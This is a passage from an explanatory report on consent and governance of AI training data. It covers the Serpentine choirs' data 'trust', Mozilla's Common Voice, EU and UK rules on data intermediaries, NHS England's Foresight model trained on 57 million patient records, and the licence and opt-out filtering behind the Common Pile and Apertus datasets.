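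The gallery formed an intermediary from its own curators, legal experts and an independent data steward, Jennifer Ding, who was the choirs' main contact. Ding held online meetings to explain how the models would be trained, then ran a survey and a poll. Ding, Jäger and colleagues (2024), who ran the project, report the results in *My Voice, Your Voice, Our Voice*, the source of this account.

The survey received over 100 responses. Only 4 percent of participants were uncomfortable with Herndon and Dryhurst making a model for the exhibition, but over 25 percent were uncomfortable with other people training one. Ding and colleagues take this as a sign that openness about the use of data can reduce distrust. It may equally show that singers trusted two artists who had come to record them more than they trusted strangers. Over 92 percent wanted credit for their choir, and 34 percent wanted it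 for themselves.

The poll used Polis, an online tool in which people agree or disagree with short statements and software groups those who vote alike. It started with 20 statements about possible users and uses, and 37 people cast more than 700 votes. Two of the three groups opposed public sharing and commercial use, while the third was more permissive. About 90 percent of voters accepted sharing the recordings with users who followed the licence, and about 80 percent accepted non-commercial uses that credited the choirs and passed on the same terms.

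Hundreds of singers took part in the project, so 37 volunteers are a weak basis for speaking on behalf of all of them. The poll was also only advisory. The singers' legal control came from two documents:

- **Performance Rights Agreement:** The singers and the intermediary agreed on who could use the recordings and for what, using the rights that the law gives performers over recordings of their performances. It also covers security, credit and payment.
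- **Data Rights Mandate:** Soloists, whose voices could identify them, authorised the intermediary to exercise their data-protection rights.

This is a set of contracts and authorisations without the independent trustee that Delacroix and Lawrence had in mind. The Serpentine commissioned the exhibition that needed the recordings, and its company also acts as the intermediary. An independent steward reduces this conflict of interest but does not remove it. The project's team seems aware of the difference, since the title of Serpentine Arts Technologies' *Choral Data 'Trust' Experiment White Paper* (2025) has "Trust" in quotation marks. Dryhurst said in BCS's *The Call at the Serpentine* that they were still working out whether a trust was the best framework.

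### What the choirs' licence controls

In January 2025 Serpentine Arts Technologies (2025) issued a licence for the recordings, and its terms largely follow the poll. People may train models on the recordings for non-commercial art, research, education or private use, and need written permission for anything else. They must credit the choirs in public uses, and may not pass the recordings on or extract a soloist's voice. They must also follow a code of conduct, but the licence has only a placeholder for the code's web address.

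The gallery can revoke the licence, and it ends automatically if the user breaks any of its terms. The user must then delete every copy of the recordings, including any larger dataset that contains them. This goes much further than LAION's or BigCode's terms, but it still relies on the user to comply.

The agreement's requirement to delete the recordings does not mention models. Anyone who publishes a model trained on the recordings must release it under a specific Creative Commons licence, which is irrevocable and allows non-commercial reuse. A developer who published a model and then broke the agreement would therefore have to delete the recordings, but everyone who had downloaded the model could keep using it under that licence.

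Perry and colleagues argue that the choirs consented to training but do not decide who may adapt the model or what happens to it after the exhibition. The singers' votes did help shape the licence's non-commercial condition on published models, but the choirs have no vote on a particular model. Perry and colleagues also list withdrawal after training as an unsolved problem. A later section describes technical attempts to solve it.

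In June 2025, after the exhibition had opened, visitors to a festival could sing for the dataset with one of the choirs if they signed a rights agreement, according to SXSW London's *Holly Herndon Ai Choral Dataset Recording*.

### Common Voice: donation without a steward

Mozilla's Common Voice also collects voices from volunteers, but gives them much less say over later use. People read sentences aloud on a website, and Mozilla releases the recordings under CC0, a legal tool for giving up copyright and related rights. Anyone may train a model on the recordings and sell it without crediting the speakers, though downloaders must promise not to try to identify them.

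Both projects are opt-in, but a Common Voice speaker agrees to nearly every future use at once. That may suit people who want speech technology to work in their language, because companies and researchers can use the recordings without negotiating.

Releasing voice recordings under CC0 makes it harder for speakers to change their minds, because nobody can revoke the release. If Mozilla leaves a recording out of the next version of its dataset, copyright doesn't prevent people with an older version from keeping it. Data-protection law may still help a speaker whose voice is identifiable, but the speaker would have to find out who has the recording. In October 2025 Mozilla moved distribution to the Mozilla Data Collective, its platform for sharing datasets on terms that their providers choose. Having a single official source makes it easier to withdraw old versions from circulation.

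### Two official forms in the EU

The EU's Data Governance Act of 2022 set rules for two kinds of intermediary. A data intermediation service connects people or companies that have data with others who want to use it. A data altruism organisation collects data that people and companies give without payment for public-interest purposes such as medical research.

| | Data intermediation service | Data altruism organisation |
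|---|---|---|
| Registration | Must notify a national authority before it starts | Voluntary |
| Structure | A legal entity separate from the provider's other business | A non-profit, independent of any for-profit body |
| Main limit | May not use the data for its own purposes | May use the data only for the public-interest purposes people agreed to |
| Duty to individuals | Must act in their best interest when it helps them exercise their rights | Must make it easy to withdraw consent |

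Under the EU's Data Governance Act, a data intermediation service can ask the national authority to confirm that it follows the rules, and can then display an EU logo. Its duty to individuals resembles a trustee's, though the Act does not make it a trust. The Act would not have helped the people whose data is in LAION-5B, because it defines intermediation as setting up commercial relationships between those who have data and those who want it, which LAION never did.

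In November 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying these rules in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Intermediation services would be able to register voluntarily and would no longer need a separate legal entity. Data altruism organisations would no longer have to follow a planned rulebook. The Commission expects the changes to lower costs and lead to more new services. In June 2026 this was still a proposal, according to the UK government's *Empowering people through data intermediaries* (2026).

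The separate entity costs money but protects neutrality. A company that both handles people's data and trains models has a reason to favour its own models. Without the requirement for a separate entity, customers would have to rely more on the company's internal rules.

### Delegating data rights in the UK

The UK paper discusses the legal gap that Delacroix and Lawrence identified in 2019. UK law, which is based on the GDPR, expressly lets people delegate complaints, court action and compensation claims, but it has no express provision for delegating requests for access, erasure or portability, or objections to the use of their data. Companies cite this uncertainty when they reject requests from intermediaries. The soloists' Data Rights Mandate could face the same difficulty.

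The UK government is consulting on seven options, which differ in how much they would change:

| Option | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the data-protection law | Settles whether people can delegate these rights | Does little to build trust in intermediaries |
| Regulate intermediaries, through EU-style rules or a UK authorisation scheme | Shows people and companies whom they can trust | Adds costs for a young industry |
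| Make the largest technology firms provide automatic data transfers | Reduces delays and obstruction | Covers only a few firms |
| Voluntary certification | Quick and flexible | Companies can still refuse requests |
| Code of practice from the data-protection regulator | Courts can take it into account | Creates no new legal duties |
| Code of practice from the industry | Easy to update | Companies can ignore it |
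| New guidance from the regulator | Clarifies the existing law | Not binding |

The paper suggests that several options may have to work together. For example, a register of trusted intermediaries would achieve little if companies could still say that the law does not require them to answer.

The paper focuses on portability, which the government considers the most useful right for new businesses. The rights to object and to erasure are more useful to people who want to keep their data out of AI training, because portability gives them a copy but doesn't stop the company from using its own. If the law let people delegate those two rights as well, one organisation could send objections for thousands of people. That would ease the burden on individuals that Hong and colleagues criticised in their audit of CommonPool, although someone would still have to find each person's data.

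### Few members and little money

A data trust needs many members to bargain, but most people have never heard of one. The UK government asked for evidence in 2025 and received 59 full responses. Its *Data intermediaries* (2025) reports that respondents stressed low public awareness, along with legal uncertainty, a shortage of funding and resistance from the companies that hold the data.

Delacroix and Lawrence foresaw the first problem and suggested that the state could assign people to publicly funded default trusts, much as some countries enrol workers in pensions. People could leave at any time, and the trust would keep reminding them of the alternatives. Delacroix and Lawrence urge caution about such paternalism. Default enrolment would also recreate part of the problem with opt-outs, since a steward could agree to uses of people's data before they knew the steward existed.

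A small, determined group can sometimes achieve more. Worker Info Exchange has sent thousands of access requests for drivers and couriers who find work through apps, and it pools the answers to help them challenge unfair treatment. *From policy to practice in data governance and responsible data stewardship* (Powar, Janssen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the group's founders had already used this approach in a case against Uber, which the drivers won in the UK Supreme Court. But Uber drivers know which company holds their data and what they want from it, while the families whose photos ended up in LAION-5B did not know one another or the developers who used the photos.

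Data trusts are hard to fund, partly because the duty of loyalty bars trustees from profiting from the data, so they need fees, donations or public money. A public research grant and the Alan Turing Institute supported the Choral Data Trust. Powar and colleagues describe Device Analyzer, a research project that collected data from volunteers' phones and shared it under contract. Manual transfers and legal agreements made the project hard to expand, and it has since shut down.

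The possible income from individuals also looks modest. The UK's competition authority estimated that an automatic way to transfer Google search data would benefit users by around £1 million a year in total if another 50,000 to 100,000 people used it. That is £10 to £20 per person a year, and an intermediary would have to cover its costs out of that.

Delacroix and Lawrence ask whether the state should pay trustees as it pays many doctors. Commercial services face a similar problem under the EU rules, and Andrés Azcoitia explores how to change those rules so that an intermediary can be both neutral and economically viable. Perry and colleagues warn that if nobody pays for the work, it falls to whoever can afford to do it for free.

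### Consent by a group

When a group agrees to share its data, it also decides for the members who voted no. In the choirs' poll, about one voter in ten did not agree to share the recordings even with users who followed the licence. Delacroix and Lawrence would let dissatisfied members switch to another trust, but they accept that it is hard to decide what a departing member is owed when data concerns several people. A singer who left could not easily remove their voice from a recording of the whole choir.

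Individual consent has a similar weakness. A person who shares their DNA also reveals information about their relatives, and someone who donates their messages also donates other people's replies. Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) add in *From Clicks to Consensus* that few people read consent notices and that developers often cannot ask everyone affected, especially when they want to reuse old data for AI training.

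They propose "consent assemblies" to decide such cases. Organisers would select people at random so that the assembly resembled the affected population in age, education and other respects. Members would hear from different sides, discuss the proposed use and decide whether to allow it and on what conditions. An assembly might, for example, consider a model such as Foresight, which was trained on patient records from 57 million people in England and is the subject of the next section.

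Random selection would avoid a weakness of the choirs' poll, in which only those interested enough to vote had a say. An assembly's approval would still not be consent in the GDPR's sense, because the people concerned would not have agreed themselves. It is closer to a political decision. Kyi and colleagues cite the Irish assemblies on abortion and same-sex marriage as precedents, but in both cases the constitution changed only after a referendum of the whole electorate.

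An assembly could set the conditions while each person kept the right to refuse. That would protect people who disagreed without requiring everyone to study every proposal. The right to refuse would still be an opt-out, so it would help only people who heard of the decision in time.

### Data that is already public

A trust can bargain only over data that a developer cannot easily get elsewhere. If a choir has posted its concerts on YouTube, a developer might copy those recordings without asking the intermediary. The choirs' licence explicitly does not restrict uses of the recordings that the law already allows without permission, so it can add conditions only where a developer needs the choirs' agreement.

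A trust could exercise its members' rights to object and to erasure against developers who already have their data, if the law lets members delegate those rights and the trust knows which developers to ask. Even then, a developer may be able to rely on an exception, or may have already finished training.

The second is that new data can be worth more than what is already online. Herndon and Dryhurst designed the songbook and the recording sessions for training, and the recordings include separate microphone tracks, which a concert video does not provide. Developers who want data of that quality have a reason to accept the choirs' terms. A group whose data is rare or costly to collect therefore has some bargaining power, while someone whose holiday photo is one of billions has very little, even with a trustee.

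## Foresight: an NHS model trained on 57 million patient records

Developers cannot copy patient records from the web as they can photos, so whoever holds the records can set conditions on their use. NHS England, which runs the public health service in England, let researchers at University College London and King's College London use such records to train Foresight, an AI model that predicts what will happen to a patient next. The records came from about 57 million people, nearly the whole population of England, and nobody asked them individually for consent.

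NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* compares the model to autocomplete. Foresight learns to predict the next event in a medical history, such as a diagnosis, an operation or a prescription, much as a language model learns to predict the next word. The researchers turned each patient's record into a chronological sequence of codes. Given the start of a sequence, the model generates a possible continuation. Researchers can generate many continuations for one patient and measure how often and how soon a heart attack occurs in them.

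The model is small by current standards. *Foresight* (Ellershaw, Tomlinson and Dobson, 2025) reports that it has 243 million weights and took four days to train on eight graphics processors. The model has the same design as Meta's Llama language models but started from random weights, so everything it learned came from patient records. The team tested its predictions for about 1,500 diseases, both over the year 2023 and in the 30 days after a COVID-19 infection.

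Published figures for the training data differ. NHS England reports over 10 billion events between November 2018 and December 2023, while the researchers' slides give about 8 billion. A project poster, *Foresight-SDE* by Ellershaw, Tomlinson and colleagues, gives 13 billion events from only 51 million patients. The team may have counted at different stages of preparing the data.

### How NHS England protected the records

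Before the researchers saw the records, NHS England replaced each patient's name, address, date of birth and NHS number with a pseudonym, a code that links all of one person's records without showing who the person is. The rest of the record stayed as it was, according to *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), a complaint by medConfidential, a group that campaigns for patients' privacy.

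The researchers worked in NHS England's Secure Data Environment, a computer system where approved people can analyse records but cannot download them. The trained model stays there too. Amazon and the software company Databricks supplied computing power, but NHS England says they could not see the data, the model or its outputs. Before any results leave the system, NHS staff must check that no patient could be identified from them.

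### Permission for COVID-19 research

Foresight's patients signed no consent form, but the permission to use their records was limited to one purpose, as Lapine's consent had been.

Each general practitioner (GP, or family doctor) practice is the data controller for its patients' records, as Ali (2026) explains in *Data sovereignty and stewardship*. A data controller decides how and why personal data is used and is legally responsible for that use. In 2020 the government had GP records pooled nationally for COVID-19 purposes only. A consortium of universities gained access to these records through Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), a charity that promotes research on health data.

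Independent advisers reviewed the consortium's overall agreement several times between 2020 and 2022. They did not review its individual projects, the health minister Baroness Merron told Parliament in *Medical Records* (Merron, 2025). The consortium's own board approved the projects. Each project also needed the agreement of the board's NHS representative, according to another of the minister's answers, *NHS* (Merron, 2025). NHS England therefore shares responsibility for approving Foresight, which began in 2023.

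Foresight was announced publicly in May 2025. On 29 May a joint committee of the British Medical Association (the doctors' trade union) and the Royal College of General Practitioners emailed NHS England, asking it to pause the project and refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator. NHS England paused the project the same day.

David Wrigley of the British Medical Association said GPs had not known that data "collected for Covid-19 research" was being used to train an AI model, according to Digital Health News's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025). Kamila Hawthorne, then chair of the Royal College, wanted to be sure nobody was using the data "beyond its scope", Pulse reported in *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*.

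NHS England replied that its data protection officer would review the project, that strict controls kept the data secure, and that a group representing GPs had reviewed the consortium's agreement. But the group gave its advice in June 2020 and July 2021, at least about two years before Foresight began, so it cannot have considered this model.

Foresight was arguably COVID-19 research. The pandemic delayed treatment for many other illnesses, and studying those indirect effects requires records of ordinary care. The researchers also state repeatedly in their slides that the data was available only for COVID-19 research. But only one of the three aims on those slides mentions COVID-19. The other two are to show that the NHS can train AI models on national data and to stimulate debate about how it should use that data.

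Two weeks after the pause, NHS England's advisers examined eight other projects waiting to start under the same agreement. The minutes of that meeting, NHS England's *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* (2025), show that they supported four. They did not support the other four, mostly because COVID-19 was not central enough. One of these was a study of emergency visits for dental problems during the pandemic. Foresight, which models 1,500 diseases, was not among the eight, but it might well have failed by the same standard.

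The project was still on hold in the second half of 2026, according to medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*. The group, which is openly hostile to HDR UK, reports that the ICO accepted NHS England's view of Foresight as a COVID-19 project but found that the team had not followed NHS England's rules. The investigation report does not appear to be public, according to the group's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), so the finding is hard to assess.

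Also in 2026, according to medConfidential, the government issued a new legal instruction that allows wider use of the pandemic GP data. The instruction could permit similar projects in future, but it does not settle whether the old permission covered Foresight. It also came too late to inform the choice of anyone who had accepted the collection because it was only for COVID-19.

### Why an opt-out may not apply

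Patients in England have two ways to refuse. One is to give their GP practice a form that stops it from passing on their records for research and planning. According to medConfidential, the pandemic collection respected these forms. But the forms do not cover hospital records, and HDR UK lists hospital admissions and emergency care among the data that Foresight's researchers accessed. A patient who had signed the form could therefore still have hospital records in the training data.

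The second refusal, the national data opt-out, covers confidential information from across the NHS. NHS England did not apply it to the pandemic data because of an emergency exception, which medConfidential accepts was legitimate for COVID-19 work. Even without an emergency, the opt-out does not normally cover data that NHS England regards as anonymous. The reasoning is that a patient's confidence is not broken if no one can tell whose record it is.

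NHS England also argues that a model has to learn from "data that represents everyone" to benefit all patients. If people who opt out differ from the rest, for example because they have stigmatised conditions, leaving them out could make the model less accurate for others like them.

But some patients object to their records being used to train the model at all, and removing their names does not address that objection. The data may not be legally anonymous either. medConfidential quotes ICO guidance that pseudonymised data is still personal data, and says that NHS England's public register of data uses relies on an older ICO code from 2012.

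### Does removing names settle the matter?

A patient's history can identify them without a name. medConfidential (2026) gives the example of a woman who has had three or more children. The dates of the births are almost certainly unique to her, so anyone who knows them could find her record and read every other diagnosis in it.

NHS England's defence relies on access controls as well as the removal of names. To misuse the information about births, someone would have to be an approved researcher, search for a particular woman and risk being caught. Restricting access in this way is far safer than publishing the same records online. As long as the controls work, removing names mainly protects patients from being recognised by accident.

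Another risk is that the model might memorise parts of its training data, as some image generators have. Someone who knew the first few events in a patient's history could enter them and check whether the model predicted the events that actually followed. Foresight cannot have memorised everything, since it was trained on at least 30 events for each of its weights. But a model can learn general patterns from most patients and still memorise a few unusual histories, which are the easiest to recognise.

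medConfidential objects that such models embed patient data "in a way no one can check". That goes too far. Inside the secure system, a tester could give the model the beginnings of real histories and compare how well it completes those it was trained on and similar ones it never saw. Researchers are now developing such tests for models of health records, as in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (2026). A good result would support letting the model out of the secure system, but one test cannot rule out every way of extracting a record.

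The GPs' objection would remain unanswered even if Foresight had memorised none of the records. The GPs had supplied them for COVID-19 research, and whether training the model fell within that purpose does not depend on whether anyone can identify a patient.

### What can be removed, and when

A patient can keep their GP record out of the pool by giving their practice an opt-out form before extraction. This is the most reliable time to refuse, because the data then never reaches the researchers.

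NHS England can delete a patient's data from the secure system or leave it out of the data it gives the next project. The researchers cannot do this on request, because they see only pseudonymised records and do not know who has opted out. NHS England can also cut off a project's access to the data, as it did with Foresight in May 2025. LAION could not do that when it withdrew its dataset, because people already had their own copies.

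Deleting a record from the secure system after training does not change the model's weights. NHS England can keep the model inside that system or delete it altogether. The model is about a gigabyte, small enough to fit on a memory stick, and if a copy got out, nobody could be sure of deleting every copy.

The researchers could also retrain Foresight without the records of patients who have since refused. This would take only about four days on the same equipment, so they could do it yearly to account for new refusals. But NHS England would have to reopen access to the data, and its advisers warned that data used to train models under this agreement would not be readily available after the programme ends.

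### What the secure system records

A secure research environment can keep records that the publisher of an open dataset has no means of collecting:

| Question | NHS England's secure system | Open download, such as the original LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| Who had access? | Approved researchers with their own accounts | Anyone; the host may count downloads |
| For which project? | A numbered project that a board approved | No approval needed |
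| What left the system? | Only results that staff have checked | The whole dataset, with every download |

The Foresight researchers wrote in an August 2026 preprint, which medConfidential quotes, that they had trained several versions of the model and measured their accuracy but had not yet asked to export the figures before the pause. medConfidential asks what the publicity of May 2025 was based on. Most of it described what the model "could" do, which did not require results. NHS England's statement that Foresight "demonstrates significant potential benefits" is harder to defend, because no one outside the system had seen any evidence for it.

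These records are only as precise as the approvals behind them. NHS England's advisers complained that the documents for all eight waiting projects did not make clear which datasets the researchers would use. medConfidential alleges that every project in the consortium could open all of the consortium's data. If so, a list of what Foresight's team was allowed to open would not show what they trained on, and an auditor would need logs of which files they read.

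NHS England holds those logs and can inspect them. The ICO can require it to hand over information for an investigation. The public can read the register of data uses, the advisers' minutes and the list of projects. However, medConfidential found that the register covered the whole consortium in one line from 2020 and did not describe Foresight.

Freedom-of-information requests can reveal more, but not always everything. In response to one request, the ICO withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight (*IC-421499-H9Y4*, 2025). A patient commenting on Digital Health News' report asked how to check whether the project had used their data. Patients cannot find this out from the published records, which list projects and datasets but not patients. medConfidential wants the NHS App to show each patient every project that uses their data.

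## The Common Pile and Apertus: training only on permitted text

Foresight's researchers could retrain their small model in four days without the patients who later refused. Training a large language model takes far longer and costs far more, so its developers have good reason to sort out permissions before they start. Two projects from 2025 did so differently. The Common Pile comes close to an opt-in, because it collects text that is openly licensed by its owner or free of copyright. Apertus is a Swiss language model whose developers used ordinary web archives but first removed the pages of websites that had since refused AI crawlers, which extended the opt-out to pages archived before the refusal.

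### What the Common Pile admits

The Common Pile holds about 8 terabytes of text from 30 sources. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (*The Common Pile v0.1*, 2025) included a work if its licence let anyone use, change and share it for any purpose. The MIT licence and CC BY qualify, as does CC BY-SA, which requires people who share an adapted version to use the same licence. Licences that forbid commercial use or adaptation do not qualify. The team also included public domain works, such as US federal documents and books published in the US before 1929.

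The sources include US patents going back to 1782, debates in the British Parliament, research papers, question-and-answer sites and the openly licensed part of the second version of The Stack. For spoken language, the team hand-picked more than 2,000 YouTube channels and transcribed 1.1 million of their CC BY videos.

Ordinary web pages took more checking. The team searched 52 Common Crawl crawls for pages with a Creative Commons notice. Because such a notice may apply only to one picture on the page, they then examined the 1,000 domains with the most text and kept only those where all the content had a Creative Commons licence.

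Kandpal and colleagues concede, as BigCode did with The Stack, that an open licence doesn't mean the author had AI training in mind, although many such licences explicitly cover media and formats not yet invented. An open licence also doesn't show that the people named in the text agreed, such as those in the Common Pile's US court decisions. Before training, the team masked email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, but not names.

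### Licence laundering

Licence laundering happens when someone reposts a work under a licence they had no right to grant. If a fan uploads a copyrighted novel and labels it CC BY, a program that checks only the label will accept it, even though the author never agreed to the licence. The first version of The Stack was vulnerable to the same problem with code.

Software cannot detect laundering from the label alone, so Kandpal and colleagues judged whole sources. They used a source only if they were confident that the copyright holders themselves had supplied the licence information. This ruled out an existing collection of YouTube transcripts, a dataset of posts from the forum Hacker News, and OpenAlex, a large catalogue of research papers.

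A label can also mislead when nobody has done anything wrong. FineWeb's open licence, for example, covers only the collection, and each page's author still owns the text. Kandpal and colleagues also avoided text written by language models, because it is unclear whether anyone can put an open licence on the output of a model trained on unlicensed works.

The Common Pile team expects that its dataset still contains some unlicensed text. A government report in the public domain may quote a copyrighted book, for example. Owners may also have changed their licences since late 2024, when the team collected the data.

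### Two audits of dataset licences

The Data Provenance Initiative, the research group behind *Consent in Crisis*, had already examined how far developers could trust such labels. Its 2023 paper, *The Data Provenance Initiative*, traced the licences and sources of 1,858 text datasets in 44 collections used for fine-tuning, a second round of training that can, for instance, teach a model to follow instructions. Popular hosting sites omitted the licence in more than 70 percent of cases and had error rates above 50 percent.

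The group later extended its audit in *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (2024), which covers nearly 4,000 datasets. Fewer than a third had restrictive licences, but over 80 percent of the source material in the widely used datasets carried a ban on commercial use. A company that checked only the datasets' own licences would therefore have missed most of the restrictions.

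Several standards now specify where to record this information. Croissant, a format that the industry consortium MLCommons released in 2024, requires publishers to state a dataset's licence and creator in a machine-readable file. That same year, the Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, published a standard with fields for where data came from and how others may use it. The 2023 audit came with a tool that generates "Data Provenance Cards", which summarise the sources and licences of the datasets a developer has combined.

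These standards make a missing licence easy to spot, but not a wrong one, and even careful developers make mistakes. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers version 1.5 of Apertus, gives the licence of Mozilla's Common Voice recordings as "CC-BY-1.0", but Mozilla released them under CC0. This error is harmless because CC0 allows more than CC BY, but labelling CC BY recordings as CC0 could lead users to omit the required attribution.

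### How the Common Pile's models compare

Kandpal and colleagues tested the quality of the text by training small models of the same design, each with 1.7 billion weights, on equal amounts of text from different datasets. The model trained on a filtered version of the Common Pile beat those trained on three earlier collections of open text in every test.

FineWeb, which includes web pages regardless of licence, still gave the best results in most tests. The Common Pile did better on school science questions and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic subjects, but clearly worse on tests of everyday common sense. Its makers suspect that it has too few personal blogs, tutorials and pages about hobbies and sports. This is plausible because people rarely put an open licence on such pages, while governments and scientists often have to publish openly.

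The team then trained two larger models, called Comma, with 7 billion weights each. The first, trained on 1 trillion tokens, beat models of the same size and training budget, such as Meta's first Llama, on more than half of the tests and was especially good at writing code. The second, trained on 2 trillion tokens, roughly matched Llama 2.

These rivals dated from 2023 and 2024, and developers were by then training models for much longer. Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, which is about the same size as Comma but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better on most tests. Comma could not easily catch up by training for longer, because the Common Pile doesn't have enough text. To reach 2 trillion tokens, the team had to repeat some sources up to 16 times, and repetition helps less and less.

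### How Apertus applies a refusal to old pages

Apertus had no such shortage. The universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre trained it on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages, and released versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights in September 2025. Most of the text came from datasets derived from Common Crawl.

Common Crawl respects a site's robots.txt when it visits, but a ban added in 2023 does nothing about pages it copied in 2015. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, closed much of this gap in four steps:

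1. They ranked web domains by how much text each supplied to FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart, FineWeb-2, and took the top million English and top million non-English domains.
2. They downloaded the robots.txt file of every domain that was still online, as it stood in January 2025.
3. They looked for bans on 11 AI-related crawlers, including GPTBot, ClaudeBot and CCBot, or on all crawlers.
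4. If a site banned at least one of them, they removed its pages from every crawl between 2013 and 2024.

This removed about 8 percent of the English text and 4 percent of the rest.

Apertus's developers counted a ban on any one of these crawlers as a refusal of all AI training. This helped site owners whose lists of crawlers were incomplete. Of the removed English documents that the team counted, 82 percent came from sites that banned GPTBot, but only 2 percent came from sites that banned Huawei's crawler.

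The filter still treats the lack of an opt-out as permission, and it checks only the top two million sites. A smaller blog could have banned every AI crawler by 2025 and still have its older pages in the training data.

Programmers had less time than website owners to opt out of Apertus's training data. Some of the code came from StarCoderData, which reflects opt-outs only up to February 2023, almost two years earlier than the opt-outs applied to web pages.

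### Where the two rules disagree

Whether text from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, counts as permitted depends on whose permission is required. Its users publish their answers under CC BY-SA, so the Common Pile includes them. But the company that runs the sites blocks AI crawlers, and *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) lists stackexchange.com among the sites that lose the most pages under the same filter that Apertus uses.

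| | Common Pile | Apertus (web pages) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose decision counts | The copyright holder's | The website owner's |
| If nobody has said anything | The text stays out, unless it is in the public domain | The text stays in |
| A newspaper that blocks GPTBot | Out, unless it has an open licence | Out |
| A copy of its article on someone's blog | Out, unless someone has laundered the licence | In, if the blog blocks no AI crawler |
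| A Stack Exchange answer | In | Out |

The Common Pile's rule fits copyright law better, because the author's licence governs the text wherever it appears. But a user who licensed their text only by accepting a site's terms may not have thought much about the licence. Apertus's rule is easier to apply to billions of pages.

Like a filter based on Common Crawl's registry, Apertus's filter works by domain and misses copies on other domains. To see how many remain, Fan and colleagues searched a dataset for documents that shared a run of 50 words with an article from nytimes.com. These documents made up 0.354 percent of the dataset before filtering and 0.267 percent afterwards, so about three quarters of the overlap remained. Many of the remaining matches were republished articles, including one on a personal blog.

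### After the release

Anyone can download Apertus, so its developers cannot recall it when someone objects later. They prepared for this in two ways.

Apertus was trained with a method called Goldfish loss, which makes a model less able to recite its training text. Training normally adjusts a language model's weights for every token it predicts, but Goldfish loss skips the adjustment for about one token in 50. A hash of the preceding text determines which tokens are skipped, so the same ones are skipped each time a passage recurs. If the model later begins to reproduce the passage, it usually diverges at a skipped token because it was not trained to predict that token there. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that the method prevented word-for-word recall even of passages that appeared 128 times in training. It does not stop the model from stating a fact about a person in other words.

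The other was a filter for the model's answers. According to the use policy, quoted in a thread titled *Apertus* on the Open Source Initiative's forum, a regularly updated file of hashes will reflect people's deletion requests. Anyone who runs the model is supposed to download the file every six months and use it to remove personal data from the output. But Swiss AI's model card, *Apertus-70B-2509*, says that "currently no output filter is provided". A filter would also leave the information in the weights, and its protection would depend on each user applying it.

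A new version is the best chance to honour later refusals, but the Apertus team largely missed it with Apertus 1.5, released in July 2026. According to the Swiss National AI Institute, the model's training data runs up to April 2026, yet the team reused the robots.txt list from January 2025. If a newspaper first banned GPTBot in March 2025 and did not ban Common Crawl's CCBot, its articles, including those published after the ban, could still be in the training data.

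Version 1.5 can also interpret pictures, and the team was less strict about these. The institute lists a set of 12 million pictures from LAION under the MIT licence, which can cover only the list, not the photographs. It also lists a newly captioned edition of DataComp-1B, a selection from CommonPool. It mentions robots.txt filtering for two other image datasets but not for these two. The Swiss AI Initiative, which runs the project, advertised the first version as "Compliant at Scale", but its website for version 1.5 uses "Responsible at Scale", which is vaguer but more accurate.

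### What honouring refusals costs

Fan and colleagues measured the effect of excluding refused pages by training pairs of models that differed only in whether their data included those pages. The models had 1.5 billion weights. In the main experiment, the team trained them on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages. For the specialist fields, the team took a model trained on 1.6 trillion permitted tokens and added refused pages from one field during the last 100 billion tokens.

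| Test | Permitted text only | With refused text |
|---|---|---|
| Average of ten general tests | 42.8% | 42.5% |
| Questions about *New York Times* articles | 27.5% | 28.9% |
| Biomedical research questions | 61.4% | 63.0% |
| Claims about public health and science | 44.5% | 46.9% |

The general tests show no loss in performance, since a difference of 0.3 points is well within chance. When the team also removed 1,158 news publishers, whether or not they had refused, the average score hardly changed. But the model trained only on permitted text was noticeably worse at answering questions about facts from tables and lists, and at recognising false claims designed to mislead it.

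Of the three specialist fields, Fan and colleagues report a consistent loss only in medicine. Adding back refused pages from news sites or from mathematics and science sites made no clear difference. Medicine may have stood out partly because the medical sites, such as WebMD, supplied about 10 billion tokens, against 1 billion from the news sites and 1.4 billion from mathematics and science. In a shorter version of the experiment, the refused medical pages raised the score on one of the two medical tests by 0.6 points and lowered it on the other by 0.4.

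Republished articles probably help explain why honoring opt-outs reduces a model's performance so little. Fan and colleagues think that a model can pick up the facts in a newspaper from copies of its articles and from other websites. Learning facts this way doesn't mean the opt-out failed, because copyright does not protect facts. But where the model learned from a copied article, performance held up partly because the opt-out did not keep that article out of the training data. A filter that also caught the copies might reduce performance more.

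### Would the largest models lose more?

A model with 1.5 billion weights is tiny by 2026 standards, and Fan and colleagues accept that larger ones might lose more. Their results give a reason to think so. The questions about *New York Times* articles had four possible answers, so guessing would score 25 percent. The small model scored 28.9 percent even after training on the articles, so it had learned very little from them that a filter could remove. GPT-4o, a far larger OpenAI model, scored 89.8 percent without seeing the articles during the test. This shows that large models have learned many things that this experiment could not test, although GPT-4o may not have needed the *Times*, since it could have learned the facts from other sources or worked out some answers.

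Apertus is a much larger example, but nobody trained an unfiltered version to compare it with. Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that the 70-billion-parameter version matched Meta's Llama 3.1 of the same size on tests of general language understanding, scoring 67.5 percent to Llama's 67.3. On MMLU it scored 65.2 percent, well behind Llama's 75.9. The filter is only one possible reason for that gap, because about 40 percent of Apertus's training text was in languages other than English and MMLU is in English.

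The 2026 results do not settle the matter either. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) reports a direct comparison for a small model that draws conclusions from research articles. Fine-tuning it only on permissively licensed articles lowered its accuracy by 1.2 percentage points. But the restriction also cut the training set from 2,657 articles to 1,431, and a random cut of the same size might have lowered accuracy as much.

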